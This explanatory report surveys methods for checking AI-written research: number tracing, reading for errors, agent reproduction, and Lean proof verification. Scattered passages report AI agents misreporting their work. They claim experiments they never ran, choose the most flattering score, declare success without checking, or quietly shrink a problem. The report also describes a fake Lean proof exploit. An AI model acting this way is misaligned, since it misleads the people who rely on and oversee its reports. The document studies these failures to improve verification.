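The checker certifies only about a third of the numbers that can be traced, and 23% of all the results it examines. The researchers looked at 37 traceable numbers that it missed. For 13, it had found the right entry, but the score fell just short, usually because the sentence reported several numbers. If the sentence in the earlier example had 25 relevant words and shared only two with the label, its score would drop to 0.08. For another 18, a different entry scored higher, often a log line or a vague label. For the last six, a decoy scored as well as the real number.

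The 23% also leaves out whole numbers, which the checker ignores. The checker would therefore miss false claims in some of the failed submissions, where the paper reported 400 rounds of training but the logs showed 320, or ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine.

In the two samples, 57% and 72% of the uncertified numbers were traceable after all, so a missing certificate is not a reason to suspect a number. If a paper contained 300 results of the kind the checker reads, the checker would certify about 69 and somebody would have to look up the other 231. At five minutes each, that would take about 19 hours, and most of the work would confirm numbers that were right.

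The files can also be too large to check. The checker failed to finish on 15 submissions within its limit of 20 to 40 minutes and crashed on two more. Another 16 were too big for the researchers' storage. The researchers attribute these gaps to the largest submissions, which are also the hardest for a reader to check by hand. Faster code and more storage would probably solve this, since the method is simple.

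### A language model as the tracer

A language model can make connections that word matching misses. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions and evidence as the human annotators, including the three best matches from the files. The table compares the methods on 129 numbers not used for tuning, of which 94 were traceable and 35 were not.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Accepted numbers that were unsupported | Traceable numbers accepted |
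|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 33 | 100% |
| Context-and-decoy checker | 57 | 6 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 11 | 97% |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 1 | 54% |

Claude settled far more numbers than the checker, with about the same precision. But of the 53 unsupported numbers, Claude accepted 19 and the checker accepted seven. All 19 were real values from the wrong place, which was the most common kind of error and the one Claude handled worst. Claude also relied on the checker to find the candidate entries, so the test doesn't show how well it would search thousands of files by itself.

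Requiring both the checker and Claude to accept a number reduced the mistakes to one in 52. This suggests that numbers both accept need no further attention, and the rest can go to a reader with Claude's opinion attached. In this test, that would have cleared 40% of the numbers without human work. Among the numbers that the checker left uncertified, 80% of those Claude called traceable were actually traceable.

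The researchers' checker finished and found numbers to examine in 99 submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% of those in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The GPT-6 Astra average comes from only four submissions.

Claude Opus 5.5's papers did almost as well as GPT-5.6 Sol's in the official audit, yet the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. The official judge has an average of about 2.4 questions per submission on tracing numbers, so it may check mainly headline results. The researchers suspect that Opus 5.5 reports those correctly and is less careful with the rest. They read 14 of its uncertified numbers, but this didn't settle the question, because some were traceable and others appeared in no file. Either way, passing a few questions about a paper is weak evidence that the hundreds of numbers in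 it are traceable.

### Two judges, two pass rates

The figure of 21 passes depends on the judge. *Beyond fabrication* describes regrading 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, using the benchmark's instructions, questions and scoring code. The official judge had passed six of the 30, one of which Claude failed. Claude passed 12, including seven that the official judge had failed.

Part of the gap may be noise. Lee and colleagues had both models grade 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times on 87% of them, and Claude on 69%. In the second grading, Claude judged 26 of the 30 submissions only once, so some of its verdicts would probably change on another try. Still, Claude failed fewer questions on average, by more than chance would easily explain.

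Nobody has established which judge is more accurate, because no human reviewed the 438 questions on which they disagreed. Lee and colleagues compared the official grading with comments from the scientists, who each read three AI-written papers. The grading matched all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had achieved its aim, and 83% of the weaknesses that the grading questions covered. But the scientists were judging the research and did not trace numbers through the files.

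Each judge may favour models from its own company. The official judge is an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's agents did best. Claude was more lenient than the official judge towards Anthropic's agents in particular, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. Both judges still ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the agents with freely downloadable models third. The context-and-decoy checker, which uses no language model, also ranked the two OpenAI agents highest. The ranking is therefore more believable than any single pass rate.

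### Attaching evidence while writing

A tracing program has to reconstruct the link between a number and its source, which existed when the agent wrote the sentence. *Beyond fabrication* suggests keeping that link, for example by inserting numbers directly from result files instead of retyping them. This would prevent copying errors, but agents in the benchmark already inserted many values automatically, and an inserted value can still come from the wrong row.

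Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, built a research system at Google that links every factual claim to its evidence. Before the system writes a paper's finished prose, a language model outlines the argument and tags each claim with its evidence, such as a line in the experiment log, a score file or a cited paper. Simple rules, applied without a language model, then check that the reported score equals the recorded score of the best run and that every item named in a tag exists.

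Next, a language model looks for contradictions and exaggerations that the rules can't detect, and the writer corrects the outline. After at most two rounds, the system writes the paper section by section, again tagging each sentence that contains a number or a citation. A final verifier compares each number with its tagged line or the lines just around it, and asks a model whether a cited paper's abstract supports the sentence. It deletes claims without a source and rewrites those that don't match. The finished paper doesn't show the tags.

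Meng and colleagues tested this on 15 papers containing 639 numerical claims, and 627 of the numbers (98%) matched their tagged evidence. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, as when the program treated "80GB GPU" as an experimental result. At most four were real mismatches.

The 98% is less impressive than it sounds because the system had already used the same kind of check to correct the drafts, so most numbers should pass. The check also accepts any value within 5% of the logged one, so a paper could report 26.26 when the logged value is 25.10. More importantly, for numbers the rule compares only values, not descriptions. If the writer tags a line that contains the baseline's score but presents that score as the new method's, the claim still passes. The annotators in *Beyond fabrication* found this error most often. Comparing contexts, as the tracing program does, might catch it,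 and would be easier here because the tag already identifies the line to compare.

Better evidence comes from an audit of 75 papers, 15 each from ScientistOne and four other AI research systems. Meng and colleagues reran the submitted solutions and compared the scores with those in the papers. ScientistOne's scores matched in all 12 papers where the comparison was possible, while the other systems' scores matched in 5 to 11 out of 12.

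Some failures were again real numbers used in the wrong place. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 gave its writer results from every stage of the research, and the writer chose the most flattering. One of its papers reported a score of 25.39 from a side experiment, but the solution it submitted had scored 22.79. ScientistOne's rules prevent this by requiring the headline score to come from the submitted solution.

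The comparison favours ScientistOne to some degree, because its developers designed the audit and adapted the rival systems to the tasks. All five tasks have a fixed scoring program that gives a definite answer to compare with, which most market reports and many scientific studies lack.

Tags also work less well for claims without numbers. One ScientistOne paper described a solver with "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but the code contained a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. The verifier checks method descriptions by how many words they share with the log, which is weak evidence that they are true. Phrases such as "near-optimal" can get through because they contain no number to compare.

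Attaching evidence makes checking easier for anyone who controls the writer, since looking up one named line takes the same effort however many files the agent has produced. It doesn't help with a report that arrives as a finished PDF without its files. A number correctly linked to its log can still come from a badly designed experiment, and a checker can find that flaw only by examining the analysis or running it again.

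## Can errors in research be found by reading, or must the work be redone?

A model can now find most of a paper's known errors by reading it, and one model found 99% in a July 2026 test. But some mistakes, such as an unsuitable simulation setting, don't show in the text, and a checker can find them only by redoing the work. Redoing the work raises many false alarms, because agents often fail to reproduce correct results.

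### How a model reads for errors

A reading checker gives a language model the whole paper and asks for a list of mistakes with their locations. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes one that calls GPT-5 twice. The first call lists possible mistakes. The second examines each one, drops those it considers false alarms, and marks any that could change a result or mislead a typical reader. The instructions tell the model to ignore matters of opinion such as novelty and writing quality.

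To find contradictions, the model compares passages that should agree, such as a percentage in the abstract and the table it comes from. Because the model has the full text, the program doesn't need to compare claims two at a time, but the model may not consider every pair.

The model checks a derivation by working out whether each step follows from the steps before it. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found a faulty step in a 2021 paper on neural networks for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. The paper's theorem was that different graphs always receive different codes. The proof took two graphs with the same code and concluded that their final nodes must match one for one. But the code depends only on the collection of values at those nodes, and the proof ignored the possibility that two graphs have the same values at different nodes.

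An unsupported conclusion goes further than the results allow. A study of a rare breast cancer found no statistically significant excess of other cancers among its patients, and concluded from this that the disease had no associated cancers. In a test by Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex objected that the uncertainty ranges still allowed a higher risk. A medical expert on their team considered the objection reasonable but minor, because the study already included caveats.

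A model can also catch errors using facts it learned in training. One paper described a dataset as having 30 million sentence pairs, and GPT-5, without a search tool, pointed out that the dataset has about 0.3 million.

### From a fifth of known errors to nearly all

In early 2025, models were bad at finding errors in research by reading it. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test built from 83 papers with 91 errors. The papers' authors had acknowledged every error, and each error had led to a correction or a retraction. A model received the text and images of a paper and had to list its errors. A reported error counted as correct only if both its location and its description matched a known error.

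OpenAI's o3 did best of ten models, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with 10.1% recall. The models rarely found the same errors when they read a paper again, so repeated readings helped. With four readings, o3 had a 37.8% chance of finding a given error at least once, though each extra reading also produces more flags to check. In those four readings, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, which made up 27 of the 91 errors.

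The precision figure is probably too low because it counts every flag outside the list of 91 errors as a false alarm. Son and colleagues judged from case studies that the papers were unlikely to contain other real errors, but Bianchi and colleagues later found several real mistakes per paper in published AI research. Although SPOT also covers other fields, its papers probably contain unlisted minor errors too.

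Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested models on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv after finding a specific error. Each model could report up to five problems per paper. o3 found the authors' error in 48% of papers when it read the PDF and 51% when it read the source file, for 6 to 8 cents per paper. Its recall was higher than on SPOT, probably in part because about half of these papers were in mathematics, where it does well.

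These figures depend heavily on which judge decides whether a flag matches the authors' error. Zhang and Abernethy used two models as judges and counted a match only when both agreed. o3 would have been credited with finding 80% of the errors if Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the only judge, and 50% if o3 had judged itself. The same two judges accepted about 30% of o3's flags as real problems, but no person checked this estimate.

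Bianchi and colleagues ran their GPT-5 checker on 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues, and it raised an average of 4.7 flags per paper. It found at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers, though most were minor. The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates hold for the full set, about 3.9 of the 4.7 flags per paper are correct, and an average paper contains between six and seven mistakes.

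The newest figures, from *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), are much higher. The paper introduces CRED, a benchmark for papers that evaluate public policies. AI can now write such papers from start to finish, in numbers too large for people to check. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

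The 99% comes from papers with one known error each, but a long AI-written report may contain dozens. The benchmark also has papers with two errors, but the researchers have not yet run all the newest models on them. The 99% also does not measure how often Codex 5.6 Sol raises false alarms. The researchers measured precision with an older model, Codex 5.5.

Other reports from 2026 also suggest rapid progress. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a Russian news article, reports that language models beat people at finding flaws in clinical studies' methods, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99%. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (August 2026) reports that agents were proving adept at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases.

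### How many of the warnings are real?

A model that is good at finding known errors may still give unreliable warnings about papers that nobody has checked. In November 2026 a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The post described an audit of 50,000 papers, but *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most were only screened for problems like plagiarism, retractions and chatbot text. The 872 errors came from a closer reading of 659 papers.

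Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the reported errors in papers Torrey knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper on how the chemical make-up of galaxies changes over time. Claude flagged the paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, even though he had co-written one of the papers that criticise it. Claude's proposed correction was barely readable and relied on a method of calibrating the observations that the field generally avoids. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 reported errors are the AI's own mistakes, and that people spent their time correcting the AI. Torrey checked too few errors to estimate a false-alarm rate.

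The mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez reports the opposite experience in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026). Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers and confirmed errors in all five that it flagged. One of the five was a 2023 paper co-written by Castillo-Ramirez, who had long wondered whether a subtle calculation in its last section was correct. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a mistake in the proof of one of the theorems.

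The difference may lie in the kind of error. Anyone who knows the field can determine whether a step in a proof follows by working through it. Whether simulations "match" observations is a judgement, and a model that applies one strict reading will find fault with many sound papers. Bianchi and colleagues told their checker not to flag such judgements and measured a precision of 83%. A long market report or policy analysis contains many more of these judgements than a mathematics paper does.

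### An agent that redid 111 physics papers

Some errors cannot be found by reading the paper alone. Lee and colleagues audited papers by AI agents and found 68 submissions that claimed work the agent had not done, which a reader without the files could not have known. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), Huang, a physicist at Princeton University, tested how much a checker finds when it redoes the calculations.

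All 111 papers used Quantum ESPRESSO, a free program that calculates the properties of materials from the laws of quantum mechanics. For each paper, Huang gave a new copy of Claude Opus 4.6 the paper's text and short notes on the software. The agent read the paper, wrote a plan with the numbers to reproduce, ran the calculations, and compared its results with the published ones. Each copy had two to four hours.

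Across 571 numerical claims, 75.8% of the agent's results were within 5% of the published value, and the median difference was 0.9%. The score leaves out claims the agent decided it could not attempt in the time. In early trials, the agent often wrongly decided that the software could not do a calculation. After it was given two short text files on the software's commands and settings, and a rule to consult them before giving up, it no longer made this mistake on a set of 15 papers.

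The agent also raised 88 substantive concerns about the methods of 47 papers, or 42% of the total. Three came up while it was reading, 22 after a calculation failed, 49 after a calculation worked and the agent compared the result with the paper, and 14 after further cross-checks. So 85 of the 88 arose only after the agent had attempted a calculation.

For example, one paper gave an energy gap in tungsten disulphide as 571 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt). The agent calculated 429 meV. To test its method, it calculated the same gap for a related material, molybdenum disulphide, and came within 2% of the paper's value. Experiments on tungsten disulphide have measured 400 to 410 meV, much closer to the agent's result. The paper's 571 meV looks plausible, and a reader would have had to know the experimental values to doubt it.

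These figures do not show how much a careful reading would have found. Huang told the agent to reproduce each paper, not to criticise it, so it had no reason to list faults while reading. Reviewers had also probably removed many of the errors that reading can catch before the papers were published. Huang acknowledges both points and predicts that reading would find a larger share of the errors in unreviewed papers. Most AI-written reports have not been reviewed. Huang also classified the concerns alone, after the runs. The timing of a concern does not show whether it is right.

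Huang then had Claude examine one of the papers in depth. The paper predicted that transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony would meet the industry's targets at lengths below 10 nanometres. Claude noticed that the paper assumed the contacts had no electrical resistance. It calculated that a 5-nanometre device would miss its target if the contact resistance exceeded 31 units, while a 7-nanometre device could tolerate 125. The best contact made so far with such thin materials has a resistance of 123. The main claim therefore holds at 7 nanometres, is marginal at 6 and fails at 5. The journal's reviewers raised 21 concerns about the paper in 2016, but the missing contact resistance was not among them.

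The agent made a mistake of its own, which a workshop reviewer found by reading. It had drawn a straight line through three calculated vibration frequencies and reported a negative value where the line ended. The reviewer recognised that the frequencies should follow a curve, so the negative value was an artefact. Running a calculation guards against invented numbers, but an agent can still misread the result.

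A larger experiment suggests the same thing. In late 2026, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. They mostly studied small language models, so an agent could check any result by running code. Maier's article about the experiment, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), concludes that agents check work reliably when they run the code. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

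### Running the original code

The simplest way to redo an analysis is to run the researchers' own code on their data. This can still be hard, because the scripts may depend on being run in an order that nobody wrote down, load files from a folder on a researcher's laptop, or show a graph on screen without saving it.

*PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of reproducing a paper's results among several agents. One installs the software and works out the order of the scripts. Another runs them, repairs what breaks, and edits copies of the scripts so that they save every result to a file. A third compares the saved results with images of the paper's tables and figures. It then gives a score of 1 if the main findings do not reproduce, 2 if they hold but the code contains minor errors, 3 if there are small differences in presentation, such as rounding, and 4 if the main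 findings reproduce fully.

PaperRepro gave the same score as people did on 44.6% of 112 social science papers, at $1.93 per paper. This rose to 50.9% after Zhang and colleagues corrected mistakes in the test set. But 51 of the 112 papers in the corrected set have a true score of 4, so always answering 4 would have matched 45.5% of the time. PaperRepro correctly identified only 14% of the papers with minor code errors, which is where a checker would add most to a simple rerun. The agents ran on GPT-4o, released in 2024, so current models would probably do better.

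A company that audits research ran agents on all 168 papers chosen for talks at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, according to a Chinese news article, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026). Among 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. The article describes the 58 papers that did not pass 40% as impossible to reproduce, which is too strong, since the causes of failure included missing files and outdated software libraries.

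The audit found some serious mismatches. One paper's main selling point was that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), but 6.31% of the released model's parameters had been trained. An agent could find this only by opening the released model.

### Teams with and without ChatGPT

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams to test how much AI helps people with this work. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, data or code themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science study and look for errors in its code. The organisers already knew of errors in these studies but had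 not made them public.

| Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

AI-assisted teams did much better than AI-led teams but no better than human-only teams. The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Some participants said in later interviews that ChatGPT sped up routine tasks, but that finding subtle errors still took human expertise.

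The experiment ran from February to November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now about two years old. The AI-led teams also had to pass files and error messages back and forth, whereas today's agents run code directly. The 37% is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do now. The drop in major errors found by AI-assisted teams may persist with better models if people check less carefully when they have an AI tool, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the weakness of the models.

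### Rebuilding the analysis from its description

A stricter test withholds the code, so the agent has to write its own from the description in the paper. This can reveal mistakes in the original code, because the agent doesn't copy them.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, did this for 48 papers in economics and political science. A language model extracted each paper's methods and blanked out every number in its results tables. The agent then received the methods, the empty tables and the data, and had to write its own code to fill in the tables. The researchers hid the results because agents in earlier trials had often copied them.

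Depending on the agent, 75% to 91% of the estimated effects had the same sign (positive or negative) as in the paper. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. Over 80% of the estimates from the best agent, GPT-5.4 in the open-source program OpenCode, fell within the original margin of error. These figures exclude effects that the agents failed to estimate, and the best agent failed to estimate 14% of the effects.

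People had already confirmed that all 48 papers reproduce, so any result that differed would be a false alarm if the agent were used as a checker. The papers report an average of 107 effects each. The best agent would have estimated about 92 of them, and up to 18 of those estimates would have fallen outside the margin of error in a paper with nothing wrong. Repeating the run doesn't show which estimates to believe, because 25% to 32% of them moved by more than the original margin of error when the same agent redid a paper.

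Kohler and colleagues attribute most of the mismatches to vague descriptions. For example, one dataset coded the Democratic Party as 200, but the paper didn't say so, and Claude Code assumed the code was 100. A language model assigned the causes of the mismatches, and human reviewers agreed with only 33 of the 49 they checked, so the exact share due to each cause is uncertain.

Newer models do better, at least in some fields. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*, asked agents to reproduce a chosen figure from each of 60 papers on quantum computing and related simulations. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 succeeded on about 93% of the papers. But experts had first found 18 papers whose text, code and results disagreed, and had corrected all but one, which they dropped because they couldn't repair it. Weaker agents sometimes declared success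 without comparing their figure with the published one, or reduced the size of the problem without saying so.

In one of the 18, the text describes a model that considers a single feature at each step, while the released code considers all of them. An agent that followed the code reproduced the advantage the paper reports, but one that followed the text did not. In the paper that the experts dropped, a figure's caption described the variance of a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1. Such a variance can't exceed 0.25, but the figure showed 0.49 because the code had calculated the variance of something else. A reader who knew that limit could have found the error without running anything.

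Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and one main claim from each of 180 studies. The model produced a usable estimate for 169. It reached the same conclusion as the study in 80% of those, but its estimate of the effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in only 24%. For a published effect of 0.30, that means an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35.

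For 82 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues compared the model with people who had reanalysed the same papers. The model reached the original conclusion in 95% of cases and the people in 83%. This doesn't show that the model is the better analyst, because the people chose their own approach, while the model was told to test the paper's claim. That instruction may have drawn it towards the paper's answer, and a checker with that tendency will miss errors.

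The model came close to the published effect about as often with only the abstract (22% of studies) as with the full paper (24%). It may therefore have been choosing a standard analysis for the claim instead of following the one the paper describes.

### Changing the analyst's choices

A result can be reproduced exactly and still depend on one debatable decision, such as which patients to include. In work from October 2026, Liu and colleagues tried to automate the search for such decisions, using 20 papers based on SEER, a US cancer registry. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol first reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 small claims from these papers, which left 579 findings that it had reproduced in full.

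Several agents then looked for choices behind each of these findings, proposed reasonable alternatives, and reran the analysis with one choice changed at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how seriously each change affected the paper's conclusions. It gave high ratings to changes affecting 55 findings, or 9.5%. For 41 of the 55, only one agent had found the problem, so running several agents found more candidates than running any one alone.

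A medical expert on the team examined ten of the high-rated cases and rejected nine. In one, the original study had found that deaths from bone cancer did not fall significantly after the 1990s. The agent selected patients by a different set of codes, which added 3,974 records, and found significant improvement. The expert judged that the new codes changed which diseases were studied and were harder to defend than the original ones. The tenth case, which needs further review, concerned a paper that attributed a rise in a rare melanoma mainly to tumours in the nose, although a direct comparison found no significant difference between the trends for nasal and other tumours.

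Ten cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the expert was a co-author. If roughly one flag in ten is useful, the 55 findings would contain five or six real problems. The agents saved the expert from rebuilding the analyses, but someone who knew the registry still had to judge each alternative.

### What redoing the work can't settle

Missing data accounted for about half of the claims that Liu and colleagues' agent could not reproduce. The cancer registry dropped Detroit from its releases in 2022, so current files no longer contain the exact groups of patients that many older papers studied. Four of the ICML papers relied on AI models that are no longer available, so nobody can rerun those experiments.

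The agents in all these studies reran calculations, but none repeated an experiment on cells, patients or materials, so they can miss errors in laboratory work. Three of SPOT's 91 errors were mislabelled or incorrect materials. If a researcher used the wrong antibody, the data file will still record the results accurately, and a perfect reanalysis will reproduce them. Holtdirk and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using data from other teams' repeat experiments where the original data were missing. The model's agreement with the papers was lower in those cases. This could mean that some of the original effects were weaker than reported, but it doesn't show that the original analysis contained a mistake.

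Rerunning the code repeats any mistake in it. Before Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, three of its organisers reproduced the selected results with only minor changes, such as updated file paths. Yet some of those studies contained coding errors, including wrongly merged datasets and badly defined variables, which a checker that only compared the output with the paper would have missed.

Writing new code from the description avoids copying such mistakes, but it can't correct a method that was wrong from the start. If the paper describes an unsuitable statistical test, a careful agent will run that test and get the published answer. Liu and colleagues gave agents only the research question and the data, leaving them to choose the methods. In 39 reports that covered the same ground as the original papers, none of the main conclusions contradicted the published ones. That is reassuring about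 those papers, but the agents used the same registry, so any error in its records would have affected both sets of results.

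## Can proof assistants check AI-written mathematics of any length?

Software can check a mathematical proof of almost any length without anybody reading it. In October 2026 a proof assistant verified every step of a proof that fills about 15,000 pages on paper. People still have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what the mathematicians intended. That usually takes far less work than reading the proof, but for laws, company policies and scientific arguments, checking the formal statement can be the hardest part.

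### How the check works

Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. This is a complete Lean proof that two even numbers add up to an even number:

```
theorem even_sum (a b k m : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines state the theorem that if *a* is twice *k* and *b* is twice *m*, then *a* + *b* is twice (*k* + *m*). The last line is the proof, which lists three facts for Lean to apply. Lean replaces *a* with 2 × *k*, replaces *b* with 2 × *m*, and expands 2 × (*k* + *m*) into 2 × *k* + 2 × *m*. The two sides now match, which completes the proof. If the writer had claimed that *a* + *b* equals 2 × (*k* × *m*), there would have been nothing to expand in the third step, and Lean would have rejected the file.

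Lean turns the last line into a full list of logical steps, and its kernel, a small program, checks each step against fixed rules. Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI model wrote the proof. If the kernel works properly, any proof that passes is valid, whereas a fact-checker's verdict is only probably right. A rejection doesn't show that an argument is wrong, because Lean also rejects correct arguments that skip a step.

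A longer proof takes more computer time to check but no more of the reader's time. Translating proofs into Lean used to take the most work, because human proofs skip obvious steps and build on centuries of published work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people spent about 20 work-years writing the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Formal proofs can now cite Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 checked theorems, and AI models do most of the translating.

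This is no longer limited to large companies. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how mathematicians can check their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a small experiment in which agents, using three personal subscriptions, took three days to write a formal proof of Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

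### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean cannot tell whether a theorem says what its author meant. Here is a theorem about company finances:

```
theorem never_a_loss (revenue cost : Nat) :
    revenue - cost ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the proof of this theorem, which seems to say that revenue minus cost is never negative, so no company ever loses money. The theorem is true only because both amounts have type `Nat`, the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). These can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, and the theorem doesn't rule out losses. With `Int`, which allows negative numbers, the statement would be false and no proof would pass.

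Many mistakes make a statement false, and Lean exposes those because nobody can complete the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. The real theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The two lines don't exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. A wrong statement that happens to be true, like the one about losses, is more dangerous because its proof will pass.

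The amount a person has to read depends on the definitions behind the statement, not on the length of the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers and powers. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code because Mathlib lacks the concepts it needs.

Sometimes the formal statement isn't the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the main theorem. One paper's main result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with checked code could easily assume that Lean checked the main result.

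Even when the statement is right, Lean may have checked a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The theorem is proved, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written version can't assume that Lean checked it.

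Bastounis and colleagues also show that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They find the problem harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which is also impossible in general. This worst-case result doesn't indicate how often an AI model mistranslates an ordinary paper. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a catalogue of AI-translated research, carries a notice that people still need to check that its formal statements match the originals.

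### Shortcuts around the kernel

Software around the kernel can also make a false proof look valid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a fake proof a few lines long that received Lean's check marks. It exploited a function that extracts a piece of a text string. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the function's mathematical definition gave an empty string, while its compiled version gave the whole string. The fake proof used both results to conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

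The fake proof used an optional feature, `native_decide`, that makes Lean trust the output of compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean records this trust as an extra axiom, an assumption it accepts without proof, and anyone can list the axioms a proof uses. Ordinary proofs rest on three standard axioms, so a fourth is a warning. Lean's developers merged a first fix within about three hours of the report and closed the issue after five days. The kernel has also had a bug, which de Moura described in August 2026. Checking proofs with a second kernel written by different programmers guards against such bugs, because a false proof would have to pass both.

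Other software can automate much of this checking. Comparator, hosted on the package site Reservoir, tests a proof against a separate file containing the intended statement and a list of permitted axioms. An AI model therefore can't pass by proving an easier statement, and a person checking the statement has only a short file to judge. Lean's benchmark lean-eval works this way, and people review each problem before anyone submits a solution. In July 2026 it accepted a proof of the odd-order theorem, a famous result about groups. According to a project page on Reservoir, the benchmark's statement was independent of the project.

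### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. It was 129 pages long, and an earlier version had a serious gap that took a year to repair. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote a formal proof of the theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents produced about 13 million lines of Lean and roughly 6 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write. At an illustrative price of $25 per million, the tokens would cost about $150,000.

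The agents shared a map that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. An agent could prove one statement while others worked on its parts. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before an agent tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, one reviewing agent passed a false lemma (a small supporting theorem), and another found the mistake by calculating a case that the first had only argued in words.

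Such mistakes waste effort but can't corrupt the result. The proof assistant would reject any proof of a false lemma. The project also derives Mathlib's short statement of the theorem from its final result, so readers don't need to trust the definitions in between.

Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems that the final proof uses, then ran Comparator and an independent kernel on the files. A full build takes 5 hours 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GB of memory, or about 560 core-hours. When Buzzard tried to compile the code on an ordinary machine, it quickly ran out of memory, and Anthropic let him use a larger one. Checking takes more work as the proof grows, but computers do the extra work.

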